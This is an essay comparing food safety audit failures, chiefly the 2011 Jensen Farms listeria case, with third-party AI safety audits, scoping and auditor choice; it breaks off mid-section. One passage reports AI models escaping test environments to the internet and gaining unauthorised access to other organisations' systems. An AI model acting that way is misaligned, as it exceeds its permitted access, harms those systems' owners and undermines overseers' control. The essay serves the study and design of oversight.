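# Why certified food plants still caused outbreaks, and what AI evaluators should learn

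## How private food audits and AI safety audits work

In a third-party audit, an organisation that is neither the firm nor its customer checks the firm against set criteria. Food companies buy tens of thousands of these audits every year, mostly because the supermarkets and restaurant chains they supply want proof that plants are clean but cannot send their own staff to inspect every plant. The practice is new in AI. Six technology companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and they will do so without most of the institutions the food industry has built around its auditors.

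Private food auditors have a mixed record. In 2008 an auditor rated a Peanut Corporation of America plant in Georgia "superior", months before salmonella in its peanut products caused an outbreak that killed nine people. Wright County Egg, an Iowa producer, received a "superior" rating in 2010, shortly before it recalled hundreds of millions of eggs because of salmonella. Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon grower, received the same rating in the summer of 2011, within days of the first illnesses in a listeria outbreak that killed 33 people.

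Each rating was a false pass, meaning a favourable audit result for a firm with a serious safety problem. We can learn little from three cases about how often audits fail, because people remember these cases for the outbreaks that followed, and nobody counts the plants that fixed a problem after an audit. Still, these firms did what their customers asked and received top marks. Either the auditors were unusually careless, or something in the way firms commission, pay for and read audits lets a dangerous plant get a high rating. If the second explanation is right, better auditors will not be enough to prevent false passes in AI audits.

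### The parties to a food audit

A private food audit starts with a buyer, such as a retailer, that requires its suppliers to hold a food safety certificate. Walmart did this in 2008 for suppliers of its store-brand products and several other kinds of food. The certificate comes from a certification body, a company that audits food plants against a private standard. The supplier usually chooses and pays this company, an arrangement known as auditee-pays.

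The certification body sends an auditor to the plant, usually for one to a few days. The auditor walks the production floor, talks to staff and reads records such as cleaning logs, pest-control visits, temperature charts and laboratory results. For each item of the standard, the auditor marks whether the plant conforms and, if it doesn't, how serious the lapse is. These marks add up to a score or a grade. The supplier gets a few weeks to correct what the auditor found, and the certification body decides whether to issue the certificate. The buyer then reads the result, often just the grade, while the people who will eat the food have no part in the process.

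Two other kinds of organisation, scheme owners and accreditation bodies, oversee audits. A scheme owner writes the private standard and approves the certification bodies that use it. Examples are BRCGS, which began as a project of British retailers, and SQF, which belongs to an American association of food retailers and wholesalers. An accreditation body checks whether certification bodies are competent and impartial by reading their files and sending someone to watch an auditor at work. The United Kingdom's national accreditation body is UKAS, and the largest in the United States is ANAB.

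By the late 1990s, big retailers were each imposing their own standard, and a supplier with ten customers could face ten audits. In 2000 a group of retailers founded the Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI) to reduce this duplication. GFSI compares private standards with a common set of requirements and recognises those that meet them, so that a buyer can accept a certificate under any recognised scheme. It does not audit plants or issue certificates itself.

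Most of this supervision takes place away from the plant, because each layer mainly examines the procedures of the layer below. The three "superior" ratings came from auditing companies' own scoring systems, not from GFSI-recognised schemes, so they are evidence against the simpler form of private auditing, without the extra layers. Studies of auditors offer more evidence than the outbreaks do on whether those layers fix the problem.

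### Private audits and government inspections

A government inspector may look at the same drains and temperature charts as a private auditor, but has legal powers that the auditor lacks. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees most foods other than meat and poultry, have a legal right to enter a plant. The plant does not choose them or pay them for the visit. They can take samples, and their agency can issue a public warning letter, suspend a plant's registration or, since 2011, order a recall. A private auditor enters under a contract with the supplier, usually on an agreed date, and the report normally stays between the supplier, the certification body and any buyer the supplier shows it to. The certification body can at most refuse the certificate, which can seriously hurt the supplier, but only if the buyer then stops buying.

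Private auditors have weaker powers than government inspectors, but they visit plants more often. US law requires the FDA to ensure that domestic plants it classes as high-risk are inspected at least once every three years, and other domestic plants at least once every five. The main private schemes usually require an audit every year, so a certified plant that isn't classed as high-risk may have five private audits for every federal inspection. The gap is wider abroad. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2025 that the FDA had averaged 917 foreign food inspections a year since 2018, against a target of 19,200. BRCGS, a private scheme, has by itself certified tens of thousands of sites around the world. Meat is the main exception, because inspectors from the US Department of Agriculture are present in slaughterhouses whenever the line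 is running.

So in much of the food supply, a private audit is the only regular outside check on a plant. This matters for AI, which largely lacks government inspectors. Government institutes test models, as described below, but those in Britain and America do so by agreement with the developer. The European Union comes closest to having an inspectorate, because its AI Act empowers the European Commission to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models itself. Elsewhere, if a private AI auditor misses a problem, there is hardly anyone else to catch it.

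### Testing a model and auditing a developer

AI "evaluation" and "audit" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. An AI evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. It might give a model a set of software systems to break into, ask it for help with a biological weapon, or set up a situation in which the model could deceive its supervisors and watch whether it does. The nearest equivalent in a food plant is the laboratory test, in which a technician swabs a surface or samples a batch and reports what grew.

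An AI safety audit is an outside check of a developer's safety claims and practices, and model tests are one part of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. "Verification" means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. "Evaluation" means any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. An "assessment" involves one or both. An "audit" is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. For audits of the most advanced developers, the paper also requires deep and secure access to information that is not public.

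A model test can miss problems that an audit could find. Suppose an evaluator tests a model before release and finds that it refuses to help with weapons. Even if that finding is sound, it doesn't show whether thieves could copy the model from the company's servers, whether the company uses a more capable model internally that no outsider has tested, or whether managers overrule their safety staff when a launch date is near. An auditor would have to ask for records and interview people to find out. Treating the test as an audit is the same mistake as a supermarket concluding from one clean swab that a whole plant is clean.

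Most outside work on AI today is much closer to a swab test than to a plant audit. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. When developers grant more access, they do so through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The same paper sets out four "AI Assurance Levels", which rank audits by how little the auditor has to take on trust. The best current practice corresponds to the lowest level, and the two highest are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

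Several kinds of organisation do this work. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Non-profit and commercial research groups such as METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous autonomy and deception. Assurance firms from accounting and cybersecurity have arrived more recently. Nobody has published a reliable headcount, but the specialist evaluators count their staff in dozens or perhaps low hundreds, while SGS, a large certification company, employs close to a hundred thousand people across all its industries. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists a good part of the specialist field on its title page, so its call for rapid growth in the number of audit providers comes partly from people whose organisations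 would carry out the audits.

The paper's opening pages also list food supply chains among the systems that already get more rigorous third-party scrutiny than AI does. They surely get more scrutiny, but the "superior" ratings are a reason for some caution about its quality.

Parts of the food model have already reached AI. In January 2025 the AI developer Anthropic announced a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, issued the certificate, and was itself accredited by ANAB, which also oversees food certifiers. This is nearly the same chain of assurance as in food. But the standard covers a company's policies, responsibilities and reviews, so a certificate does not show that any given model is safe. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a newer joint offering from the American accountants'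 institute and a company called AIUC that combines an accountant's examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

### What now calls for AI audits

The strongest push in the United States is political rather than legal. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (archived by the American Presidency Project). The accord concerns the AI systems that exist now. Its title reflects an executive order of the same day. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order replaces the term "artificial intelligence".

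webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the four layers of controls and audits that the signatories agreed to set up. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use. These controls are to pay attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and to models that break into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team then checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from those running the other three layers and oversees the fixes.

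Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and then gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

None of these measures is law. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also summarized part of the terms as "police yourselves". The signatories acknowledged that it may make sense over time to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

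The accord contained no dates. Those followed on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By then the list had SpaceX in place of xAI, which it had bought earlier in the year. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company agreed to:

| What each company is to do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
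| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

A company must have its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine, which is an odd order. An early auditor could point out gaps while the standards are still in draft, but would not be fully independent when later judging controls it had helped to shape. In September the auditor's task was to assess whether controls work. The December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, has the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like continuously watching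 the models themselves. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

European rules have more legal weight but require something narrower. The EU's AI Act obliges companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the serious risks they pose. In 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that companies can use to show they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The code's chapter on safety and security commits signatories to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to running their own tests. A company may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exemption could matter because the field is so small. The commitment is also limited to testing models,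 which leaves out much of what an audit would examine.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The Act does not require an audit, and its text appears to allow a developer to use no outside evaluators as long as it discloses this.

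Both regimes give auditors a written set of promises to check, which they badly need. METR (2025), which analyzes the European code and SB 53 together, reads the code as requiring each signatory's safety framework to describe how the company will meet the code's commitments on assessing and reducing risk. A company that publishes such a framework tells its auditor what to look for, but it also sets the standard it will be audited against.

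### What the accord leaves undefined

The accord calls for independent assessments without defining who qualifies to carry them out, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Desai criticises these omissions and notes that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who may provide it, but readers can see the gap for themselves by comparing the accord with the parties to a food audit.

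AI safety audits have no scheme owner, so "operating as intended" for now means as the company itself intended. An auditor could truthfully confirm that a weak control works as its designers meant it to. There is no accreditation body either. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors, overseen by an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American listed companies, but neither was part of the September commitments. AI audits also have no obvious counterpart to the supermarket, which can replace a peanut supplier within a week. The leading AI developers' customers have few alternatives, and the four layers give them no right to see the auditor's report, which goes to a committee of the audited company's own board.

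The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to work out standards as models improve, and they might argue that the field is too young for fixed rules. That argument has some merit. A detailed standard from 2024 would already look dated, and a bad one could encourage checkbox compliance, in which a firm meets the listed items without controlling the danger behind them. Brundage and colleagues also worry about audits that lag behind the industry. But under the accord, the companies that write the standards will also be audited against them, whereas GFSI's founders were retailers, whose own shops suffer when a supplier's food makes people ill.

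### The steps of an audit

An audit of a peanut plant and an audit of an AI developer follow roughly the same steps, and a problem at any step can lead to a false pass. First, someone decides which building or model and which dangers the audit will cover. Someone chooses the auditor, subject to any rules on independence. Someone pays for the audit, and someone else may or may not check the auditor's work. The parties agree on when the auditor will come and how long the visit will last. The auditor then gathers evidence, much of which the audited firm holds and could keep back. The auditor uses the evidence to reach a result, and readers have to judge how much that result proves. Finally, someone has to act on the findings, even when that means stopping a production line or holding back a model that is ready to sell.

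## Deciding what the audit covers

An audit's scope is the places, products and dangers the auditor will examine and the rules the auditor will apply. Someone settles the scope before the auditor arrives, often just by ordering a standard package. Jensen Farms, the Colorado grower whose cantaloupes caused the 2011 listeria outbreak, is an unusually well-documented example of what can go wrong at this step. Its auditor noted one of the probable causes of the outbreak on the front page of his report but took no points off, because it was not a fault under the audit's rules.

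### The audit of 25 July 2011

Jensen Farms was a family business that had packed cantaloupes for about twenty years without a reported food safety problem. The retailers that bought its melons required third-party audits, so the farm hired Primus Labs, which carried out about 15,000 audits a year, mostly of fresh produce. Primus subcontracted the job to Bio Food Safety, whose auditor spent about four hours at the packing shed on 25 July 2011 and scored it at 96%, a "superior" rating. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012) gives these details, which committee staff compiled from documents and interviews.

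The auditor recorded three major deficiencies: wood covered the unloading and packing tables, the hand-washing stations had no hot water, and doors stood open during working hours, which could let pests in. The minor ones included stickers in the wrong place on pest traps. Several other shortfalls were missing paperwork, such as a written procedure for calibrating thermometers. On the front page, he described how the shed washed, sorted and stored its melons, and noted that it put no disinfectant in the wash water.

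The first person fell ill six days later, according to USA Today reporting reproduced in barfblog's *Listeria-linked farm had rated high in third-party audit*. On 10 September FDA inspectors arrived unannounced and took 39 samples inside the shed. Thirteen contained listeria, a bacterium that thrives in cold, wet places and is especially dangerous to older people and in pregnancy. The final count in CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Listeriosis Linked to Whole Cantaloupes from Jensen Farms, Colorado* (2012) was 147 people infected, 33 deaths and one miscarriage. (The House report came out seven months earlier and gives 30 deaths.)

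### The auditor's marks and the FDA's findings

The FDA returned with state and local officials on 22 and 23 September to work out how the bacteria had entered the shed and spread. FDA's *Environmental Assessment* (2011) reports their findings. Bill Marler, a lawyer for victims' families, published some of the auditor's marks for the same features in Marler Blog's *Listeria Cantaloupe Outbreak*, taking them from USA Today. The last two rows of the table also draw on the House report.

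| Feature | The auditor in July | The FDA in September |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled water | 10 of 10 for floors in good condition, easy to clean and free of standing water | Water pooled on the floor beside the packing equipment, and samples from those spots carried an outbreak strain |
| Floor and drains | 5 of 5 for having floor drains where the shed needed them | The floor was hard to clean, and cleaners could not properly reach the trench drain |
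| Washing and drying equipment | 10 of 10 for a design that makes cleaning easy | Parts looked impossible to clean, and dirt remained even after staff had taken the machines apart and cleaned them |
| Wash water without disinfectant | A note on the front page, but no deduction | Absent from the published list of factors, but FDA officials told House staff it was a probable cause |
| Cooling before storage | Not among the deficiencies he recorded | No step to remove field heat, so moisture could condense on warm melons in the cold store |

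An FDA field report on the same visit describes a drain line from an old cooler that emptied onto the floor near the processing line and ran beneath it. It also describes deep crevices in the rollers that carried the melons.

The comparison is a little unfair to the auditor. The FDA's investigators knew that people had died and had laboratory results to tell them where to look, and by September the shed had been in use for weeks. Even Food Safety News' *The Primus Audit Failures and Victims’ Allegations* (2014), which lists victims' complaints against Primus, concedes that the floor may have been dry on the day of the audit. But the floor and drains had the same design in July, and the auditor's description of the washing line shows that the new equipment was already in place. His full marks for the equipment are the hardest to defend, because the audit item gave "no wood" as an example of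 good design and he recorded the wooden tables as a major deficiency elsewhere in the same audit.

So the audit failed in two ways. The floor, drains and equipment were all on the checklist, but the auditor marked them wrongly. A more careful or better trained person might have marked them correctly. The auditor also saw that disinfectant was missing and reported it accurately, but the audit's rules would have had to change for that observation to count.

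### Why official guidance was left out

In 2010 Jensen Farms cooled its melons in a hydrocooler, which runs chilled water over them and reuses it. Reused water can carry bacteria from one melon to the next, so the farm added chlorine. For the 2011 harvest it switched to a second-hand potato washer that sprayed the melons with fresh water, and it stopped adding disinfectant. Robert Stovicek, the president of Primus, told USA Today that treating the water was not "industry standard", and that according to his staff nobody had to treat water used only once. Trevor Suslow, a produce safety expert at the University of California, Davis, disagreed, saying that melons rolling over the same surfaces can contaminate one another even if the water is clean when it leaves the pipe. He thought disinfectant could have limited the outbreak, but said nobody can know for certain.

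The FDA had published draft guidance on melon safety in July 2009, and its officials told House staff that the farm could probably have prevented the outbreak by following existing guidance. But the guidance was not binding, and the FDA had no specific regulations on processing cantaloupes. Jerry Walzel, the president of Bio Food Safety, told the staff that under Primus policy auditors deducted points only for breaches of regulations. "Guidelines are opinions", he said, and if the FDA wanted growers to sanitise cantaloupes, it should have required it.

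That complaint about the FDA is reasonable, but it is a poor reason to leave a known danger out of an audit. David Acheson, a former senior FDA official, accepted in Food Safety News' *Serious Questions About Third-Party Audits* that firms are literally free to ignore guidance. But he wrote that any company doing so "is, quite frankly, looking for trouble". He also warned that if the industry treated guidance as mere opinion, the government would eventually turn all of it into regulation.

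The farm's distributor, Frontera Produce, apparently assumed that the audit tested whether the farm followed federal guidelines. Marler Blog's *The 2011 Cantaloupe Listeria Outbreak* (2013) quotes an interview after the outbreak in which Frontera's chief executive, Will Steele, said the company required suppliers to commit to following the federal guidelines that suited their operations, and also to pass third-party audits. But a supplier could pass the audit while ignoring the guidelines, because the audit did not test whether it followed them. Frontera had little chance of noticing this from the paperwork. According to a letter to the FDA from Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2012), the audit certificate gave the 96% score but listed none of the deficiencies, and Frontera's managers said they "primarily" looked at the score.

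### The auditor's earlier advice

The auditors may also have influenced the change of equipment. Walzel had audited the shed in August 2010 and given it 95%, which was also a "superior" rating. According to the Jensen brothers, one of them then told Walzel that they wanted to improve their processes. Walzel called the hydrocooler a potential "hotspot" because it reused its water, and advised them to consider other equipment. The brothers also talked to a local equipment broker before they bought the potato washer. They told House staff that they had meant to make their melons safer.

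Walzel told the staff he did not remember whether he had given the farm any advice. None of the people interviewed was under oath, as Food Safety News' *Congressional Probe Finds Many to Blame for Listeria Cantaloupe Outbreak* points out, and each had reason to blame someone else. The Democrats' letter says the auditors specifically recommended the farm's unsafe practices, which goes further than the evidence. The staff report supports a more modest claim, that Walzel criticised the old machine and the farm chose the new one with a broker's help.

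If the brothers' account is right, they responded to a sensible warning about reused water with a change that also removed the chlorine. A review of that change might have caught the problem, but nobody ordered one. At the next routine audit, the new shed scored one percentage point higher than the old one.

### The defence that they did the audit that was ordered

Stovicek told House staff that Primus audits were meant to measure a client against baseline industry standards, not to push it towards best practice. He said Primus lacked the expertise to decide which practices to promote and would be "a rogue element" if it held growers to a higher standard. Others in the business have likewise argued that auditors do the type of audit the customer asks for.

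This argument has some merit. Buyers need to compare suppliers, and they can't if each auditor applies personal standards. An auditor who marks a farm down for ignoring something its contract never mentioned will also have trouble defending the result. The retailers and the distributor could have asked for an audit against FDA guidance, but as far as the House report shows, none of them did.

This defence explains the wash water but not the floor and the equipment, which were on the checklist the customer ordered. It also depends on everyone having agreed on the baseline, but they disagreed. The chairman of the California Cantaloupe Advisory Board called the neglected practices "Packing House 101". Primus could evidently have chosen a wider scope, because it did so in November 2011, after the first lawsuit. Marler quotes the revised audit manual, which told auditors to apply crop-specific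 guidelines, or best practice from a reputable source, wherever these were stricter than the audit's own criteria.

Anyone who commissions an audit should take the defence as a warning. The auditor will probably check only what the order covers, so whoever writes the order is responsible for what it leaves out.

### How four failures still give 96%

Primus auditors mostly scored a plant by adding up the points it earned on each item and dividing by the points available. If the list had 100 items worth one point each, a plant that failed four would score 96%. It would get the same score whether all four failures involved stickers on pest traps or one of them could kill people.

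Primus failed any site that scored below 80%, so on the simple list a plant could fail 20 items and still pass. If Jensen's auditor had failed four more items, for the floor, the drains, the equipment and the wash water, the score would have dropped only to 92%. Adding questions can make an audit look more thorough, but it also makes each danger count for less. On a list of 200 items, a deadly fault lowers the score by only half a point.

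Real checklists give some items more weight than others. At Jensen Farms, the floor and equipment items were worth 10 points each and the drains 5, and Primus auditors could also give partial points depending on how serious a lapse was. PrimusLabs' *Primus Audit Scoring Guidelines* (2014), for example, sets a minor deficiency in ice testing at 3 points. But weights can't fix the problem, because a single item must carry more than a fifth of all the points to bring an otherwise perfect plant below 80%. A list can hold at most four items of that size, and food from a plant can become deadly in more than four ways.

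Additive scores also encourage checkbox compliance. A manager who wants a better score will start with the points that take the least time and money. Moving the stickers on pest traps takes an afternoon, while Jensen's second-hand washing line cost $106,208. A manager can do this without being cynical. The Jensen brothers told House staff that their inspections and past record had left them with no concerns about safety, and their two "superior" ratings probably added to that confidence.

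The usual remedy is to name some items as critical and fail any plant that fails one of them, whatever its total score. Under this rule the plant with four failures gets 96% if all four are trivial and no certificate if one is critical. Primus already had such a rule, under which one "egregious" failure was enough to fail a site. The victims alleged that any sign of pests on the product meant automatic failure, and argued that the missing hot water should have too, which a court would have had to decide. But a critical-failure rule applies only to items the auditor marks as failed. At Jensen Farms the auditor passed the equipment and did not score the wash water, so neither could trigger the rule.

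Critical items can also make safe plants fail. Suppose auditors wrongly fail a safe plant on each critical item 2% of the time. With three such items, about 6% of safe plants would fail the audit, and with ten, about 18%. Auditors who know that one mark will lose a client its customers may also find reasons to call a critical failure a major one. So a critical list has to be short, and each item on it needs a test that leaves little to argue about. "Is there disinfectant in the wash water, and at what strength?" is a much better candidate than "Is the equipment easy to clean?", as the 10 out of 10 at Jensen Farms shows.

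### Starting from the danger

In a checklist audit, the auditor looks for each listed item in the plant. A risk-based auditor first works out how the plant could hurt someone and which controls are supposed to prevent that, then spends most of the visit on the controls that matter most. Albersmeier, Schulze and colleagues argued for this approach in *The reliability of third-party certification in the food chain: From checklists to risk-oriented auditing* (2009), using audit records from QS, a large German food certification scheme.

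Financial auditors have long worked this way. Their standard model treats the chance that a serious error survives an audit as the product of three chances: that the error arises, that the firm's own controls miss it, and that the auditor misses it too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous bacteria enter a packing shed in half of all seasons, that the wash fails to remove them 20% of the time, and that the auditor overlooks the problem 40% of the time. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 4%. If the farm then takes out the chlorine and the wash fails 80% of the time, the auditor can keep the total at 4% only by cutting the chance of overlooking the problem from 40% to 10%. Nobody knows these numbers for a real farm, and the three chances aren't fully independent. The model is still useful because it shows why auditors should look hardest where a firm has weakened its own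 defences.

At Jensen Farms, the obvious place for a risk-based auditor to start was how the melons were washed. The front page of the 2010 audit mentioned chlorine in the water, and the front page of the 2011 audit mentioned its absence. Anyone who compared the two would have seen that the farm had changed its washing line and stopped using disinfectant within a year. An auditor might not have thought of listeria, which had not caused an outbreak from whole melons before. But Marler counts at least 15 earlier cantaloupe outbreaks since 1985, most of them salmonella, and disinfectant in the wash water guards against both bacteria.

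The main weakness of risk-based auditing is that it depends on the auditor's judgment. Two auditors who disagree about which risks matter most will examine different things, which makes their results harder for buyers to compare. A weak auditor may also do worse when choosing what to examine than when following a good checklist. The sensible compromise is to require a short list of critical items and let the auditor spend the remaining time investigating the risks they identify.

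### How a developer can narrow an AI audit

An AI developer can honestly get a favourable audit by ordering a narrow one. It can limit the audit to a single model, usually the one it is about to release, which leaves out older models still in use and any that only its staff can use. It can also limit the audit to one version of that model. Developers keep changing a model until its release, and often afterwards, by training it further, rewriting its standing instructions, or giving it new tools such as a web browser. An evaluator who tested an earlier version has described one that customers may never use, much as the auditor of Jensen Farms in 2010 described a shed that still had chlorine in its water.

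The list of dangers can be narrow too. Brundage and colleagues want audits of leading developers to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and harms that emerge as people use AI, such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm. The White House accord's list is narrower, and an auditor who kept to it would have no reason to look at addiction or self-harm. The accord does name "cybersecurity", but that could mean a model's ability to attack other people's systems, the company's ability to protect its own, or both. If a scope document doesn't define the term, the developer can choose whichever meaning is easier to satisfy.

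The audit also needs rules to measure against. Primus measured farms against regulations but not the guidance. The accord lets an AI auditor measure a company against nothing but its own intentions. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors use the company's stated policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. Auditing against best practices would have caught Jensen's wash water, at least if Suslow's view of best practice had been used instead of Stovicek's. The same argument would come up constantly in AI, because much of what counts as good practice is unwritten or changes within months. It is safer to agree in advance on named documents and on which one takes precedence when they conflict.

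An average score can hide a dangerous failure in an AI test, just as it can in a food safety audit. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 1,000 harmful requests, 100 in each of ten categories, and the model refuses 96% of them. If the report gives only that average, readers can't tell whether the 40 failures were spread evenly, four to a category, or all concerned biological weapons. In the second case, the model helped with 40% of the biological weapons requests.

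A critical-failure rule would help here, but it is harder to write for AI than for food. Anyone can measure the chlorine in a tank, and food scientists broadly know how much is enough. Testers with enough time and skill have usually found some way around a model's safeguards, so a rule that fails a model for any harmful answer would fail nearly all of them. The rule would have to set limits on how much real help a harmful answer can give and how easily testers can get it, and AI evaluators don't yet agree on those limits. A commissioner who wants critical items in an AI audit will have to negotiate each one, preferably before anyone has seen the test results.

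### Auditing the whole organisation

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine a developer's practices as a whole. They write that harm comes from the way software, computing hardware and management interact, so someone who tests one part alone may draw the wrong conclusion about the rest. They call this an abstraction error. The FDA's sampling at Jensen Farms shows how one could happen. Every sample from the melon fields, including the melons, tested negative for listeria. An auditor who tested only melons in the field would have found nothing wrong, because the listeria probably got onto the melons in the packing shed and then grew in cold storage.

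The strongest reason for a wide scope is that a model can do damage without going on sale. A developer's staff may use a new model for months to write code or run experiments, with access to internal systems that no customer would get, and thieves can steal it during that time. An auditor hired to examine only how a released product behaves with customers would also have had no reason to inspect the test environments from which Anthropic's models reached other organisations' systems.

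A wider audit costs more money and gives the auditor access to more secrets, and each outsider with access is another way those secrets could leak. Few organisations have experts in biology, hacking, machine learning and corporate governance, so Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or joint teams. Widening an audit also makes it shallower unless the visit gets longer. An auditor who covers 100 items in four hours has less than two and a half minutes for each, including the time to walk between them. An audit of an entire AI company on a small budget could easily become a series of equally rushed interviews.

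Brundage and colleagues allow individual audits to specialise, as long as the audits together cover everything. That seems right, but nobody currently has the job of checking that they do. Under the accord, each of the six companies could hire one auditor for one part of its work, and all six audits could leave out the same danger. The board committee that receives the auditor's reports is the obvious candidate for the job. It could list the company's models, sites and main dangers, and record when an outsider last examined each one, so that the company could order narrow audits and be open about what they leave out.

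The scope of an audit is also easier to set in food than in AI. A packing shed has walls and a short list of products, and scientists have studied for decades how melons make people ill. A general-purpose AI model has countless uses, and its most serious dangers may be ones nobody has seen yet. A fixed scope will therefore become outdated sooner in AI, and auditors need the right to widen it during the audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust their scope as problems emerge, and to define their own measures instead of only confirming the company's.

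### When firms decide whether a rule applies to them

An even simpler way for a firm to narrow an audit is to decide that it doesn't need one. New York City's Local Law 144 shows how this can happen under a binding law. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a ban on automated hiring tools that have not had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool. The audit compares how a tool treats candidates of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups, but it doesn't cover age or disability.

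The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or can overrule people's conclusions. An employer whose recruiters consider the tool's score alongside other factors can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to publish or explain that conclusion.

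In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 of the required notices. The researchers could not tell from outside how many of the rest had broken the law, because an employer without a published audit might use no hiring tool, might use one that it considers outside the law, or might be ignoring its duty.

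The city's enforcers did little to distinguish compliant companies from non-compliant ones. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, which is a weak method because candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool nobody has told them about.

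The same gap exists in rules for the most capable AI models, although Local Law 144 deals with hiring discrimination and an employer's choice of software is much harder to see than a famous AI company's new model. The European code exempts models similar to one already shown to be safe, and the developer using the exemption makes the first judgment about what counts as similar. The exemption is sensible because testing every small update from scratch would waste the time of scarce evaluators. But it would be much safer if the developer had to write down its reasons where an outsider could check them. The New York law has no such requirement, so when an employer posts no audit, outsiders can't tell whether the law required one.

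### What a scope document must record

Whoever commissions an AI safety audit should settle the following in writing before the work starts:

- Which models the auditor will examine, identified by version and including those that only staff use, and with which tools and safeguards switched on.
- Which parts of the company the auditor may enter or question, such as security teams, test environments, contractors and senior management.
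- Which dangers the audit covers, which it leaves out, and who decided to leave them out and why.
- Which documents the auditor will apply, whether non-binding guidance counts, and which document prevails if the company's own policy is weaker.
- What the company has changed since the last audit, including any safeguard it has removed or replaced.
- Which failures are enough to fail the audit on their own, and how the auditor will combine the other results.
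- What happens when the auditor sees something dangerous that no item covers. The auditor should be able to widen the scope, and to report it if the company refuses.
- Any rule or commitment that the company believes does not apply to it, with its reasons.
- Who will receive the scope document. Everyone who sees the result should also get the scope, because a buyer who had only Jensen's certificate could not have known that the 96% left out the FDA's guidance.

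## Choosing the auditor

In private food auditing, the supplier usually chooses the certification body that audits it, and its managers have little reason to prefer the one most likely to find fault. Auditor shopping means choosing an auditor in the hope of a favourable result. It works only if some auditors are more lenient than others, meaning that they would report fewer or milder problems at the same site.

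Shopping for a lenient auditor can increase false passes even if no auditor changes how it works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict certifier catches a dangerous fault in 60% of the plants that have one, and a lenient certifier in 30%. If the faulty plants split evenly between the two, 55% of them get a false pass. If four in five go to the lenient certifier, 64% do. That share rises further if the strict certifier relaxes its audits because it is losing clients.

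### How food plants choose a certifier

The best evidence from the food industry comes from the records of the British Retail Consortium (BRC), whose scheme is now called BRCGS. Bar and Zheng (2019) used these records in *Choosing Certifiers* to study how manufacturers pick a certification body. BRC auditors grade each site from A to D, and only a D means failure. Between 2011 and 2015, 85% of the grades at certified American sites were As, according to *How Far is a Producer willing to go for a Certified Body?*, a summary from the Agricultural & Applied Economics Association.

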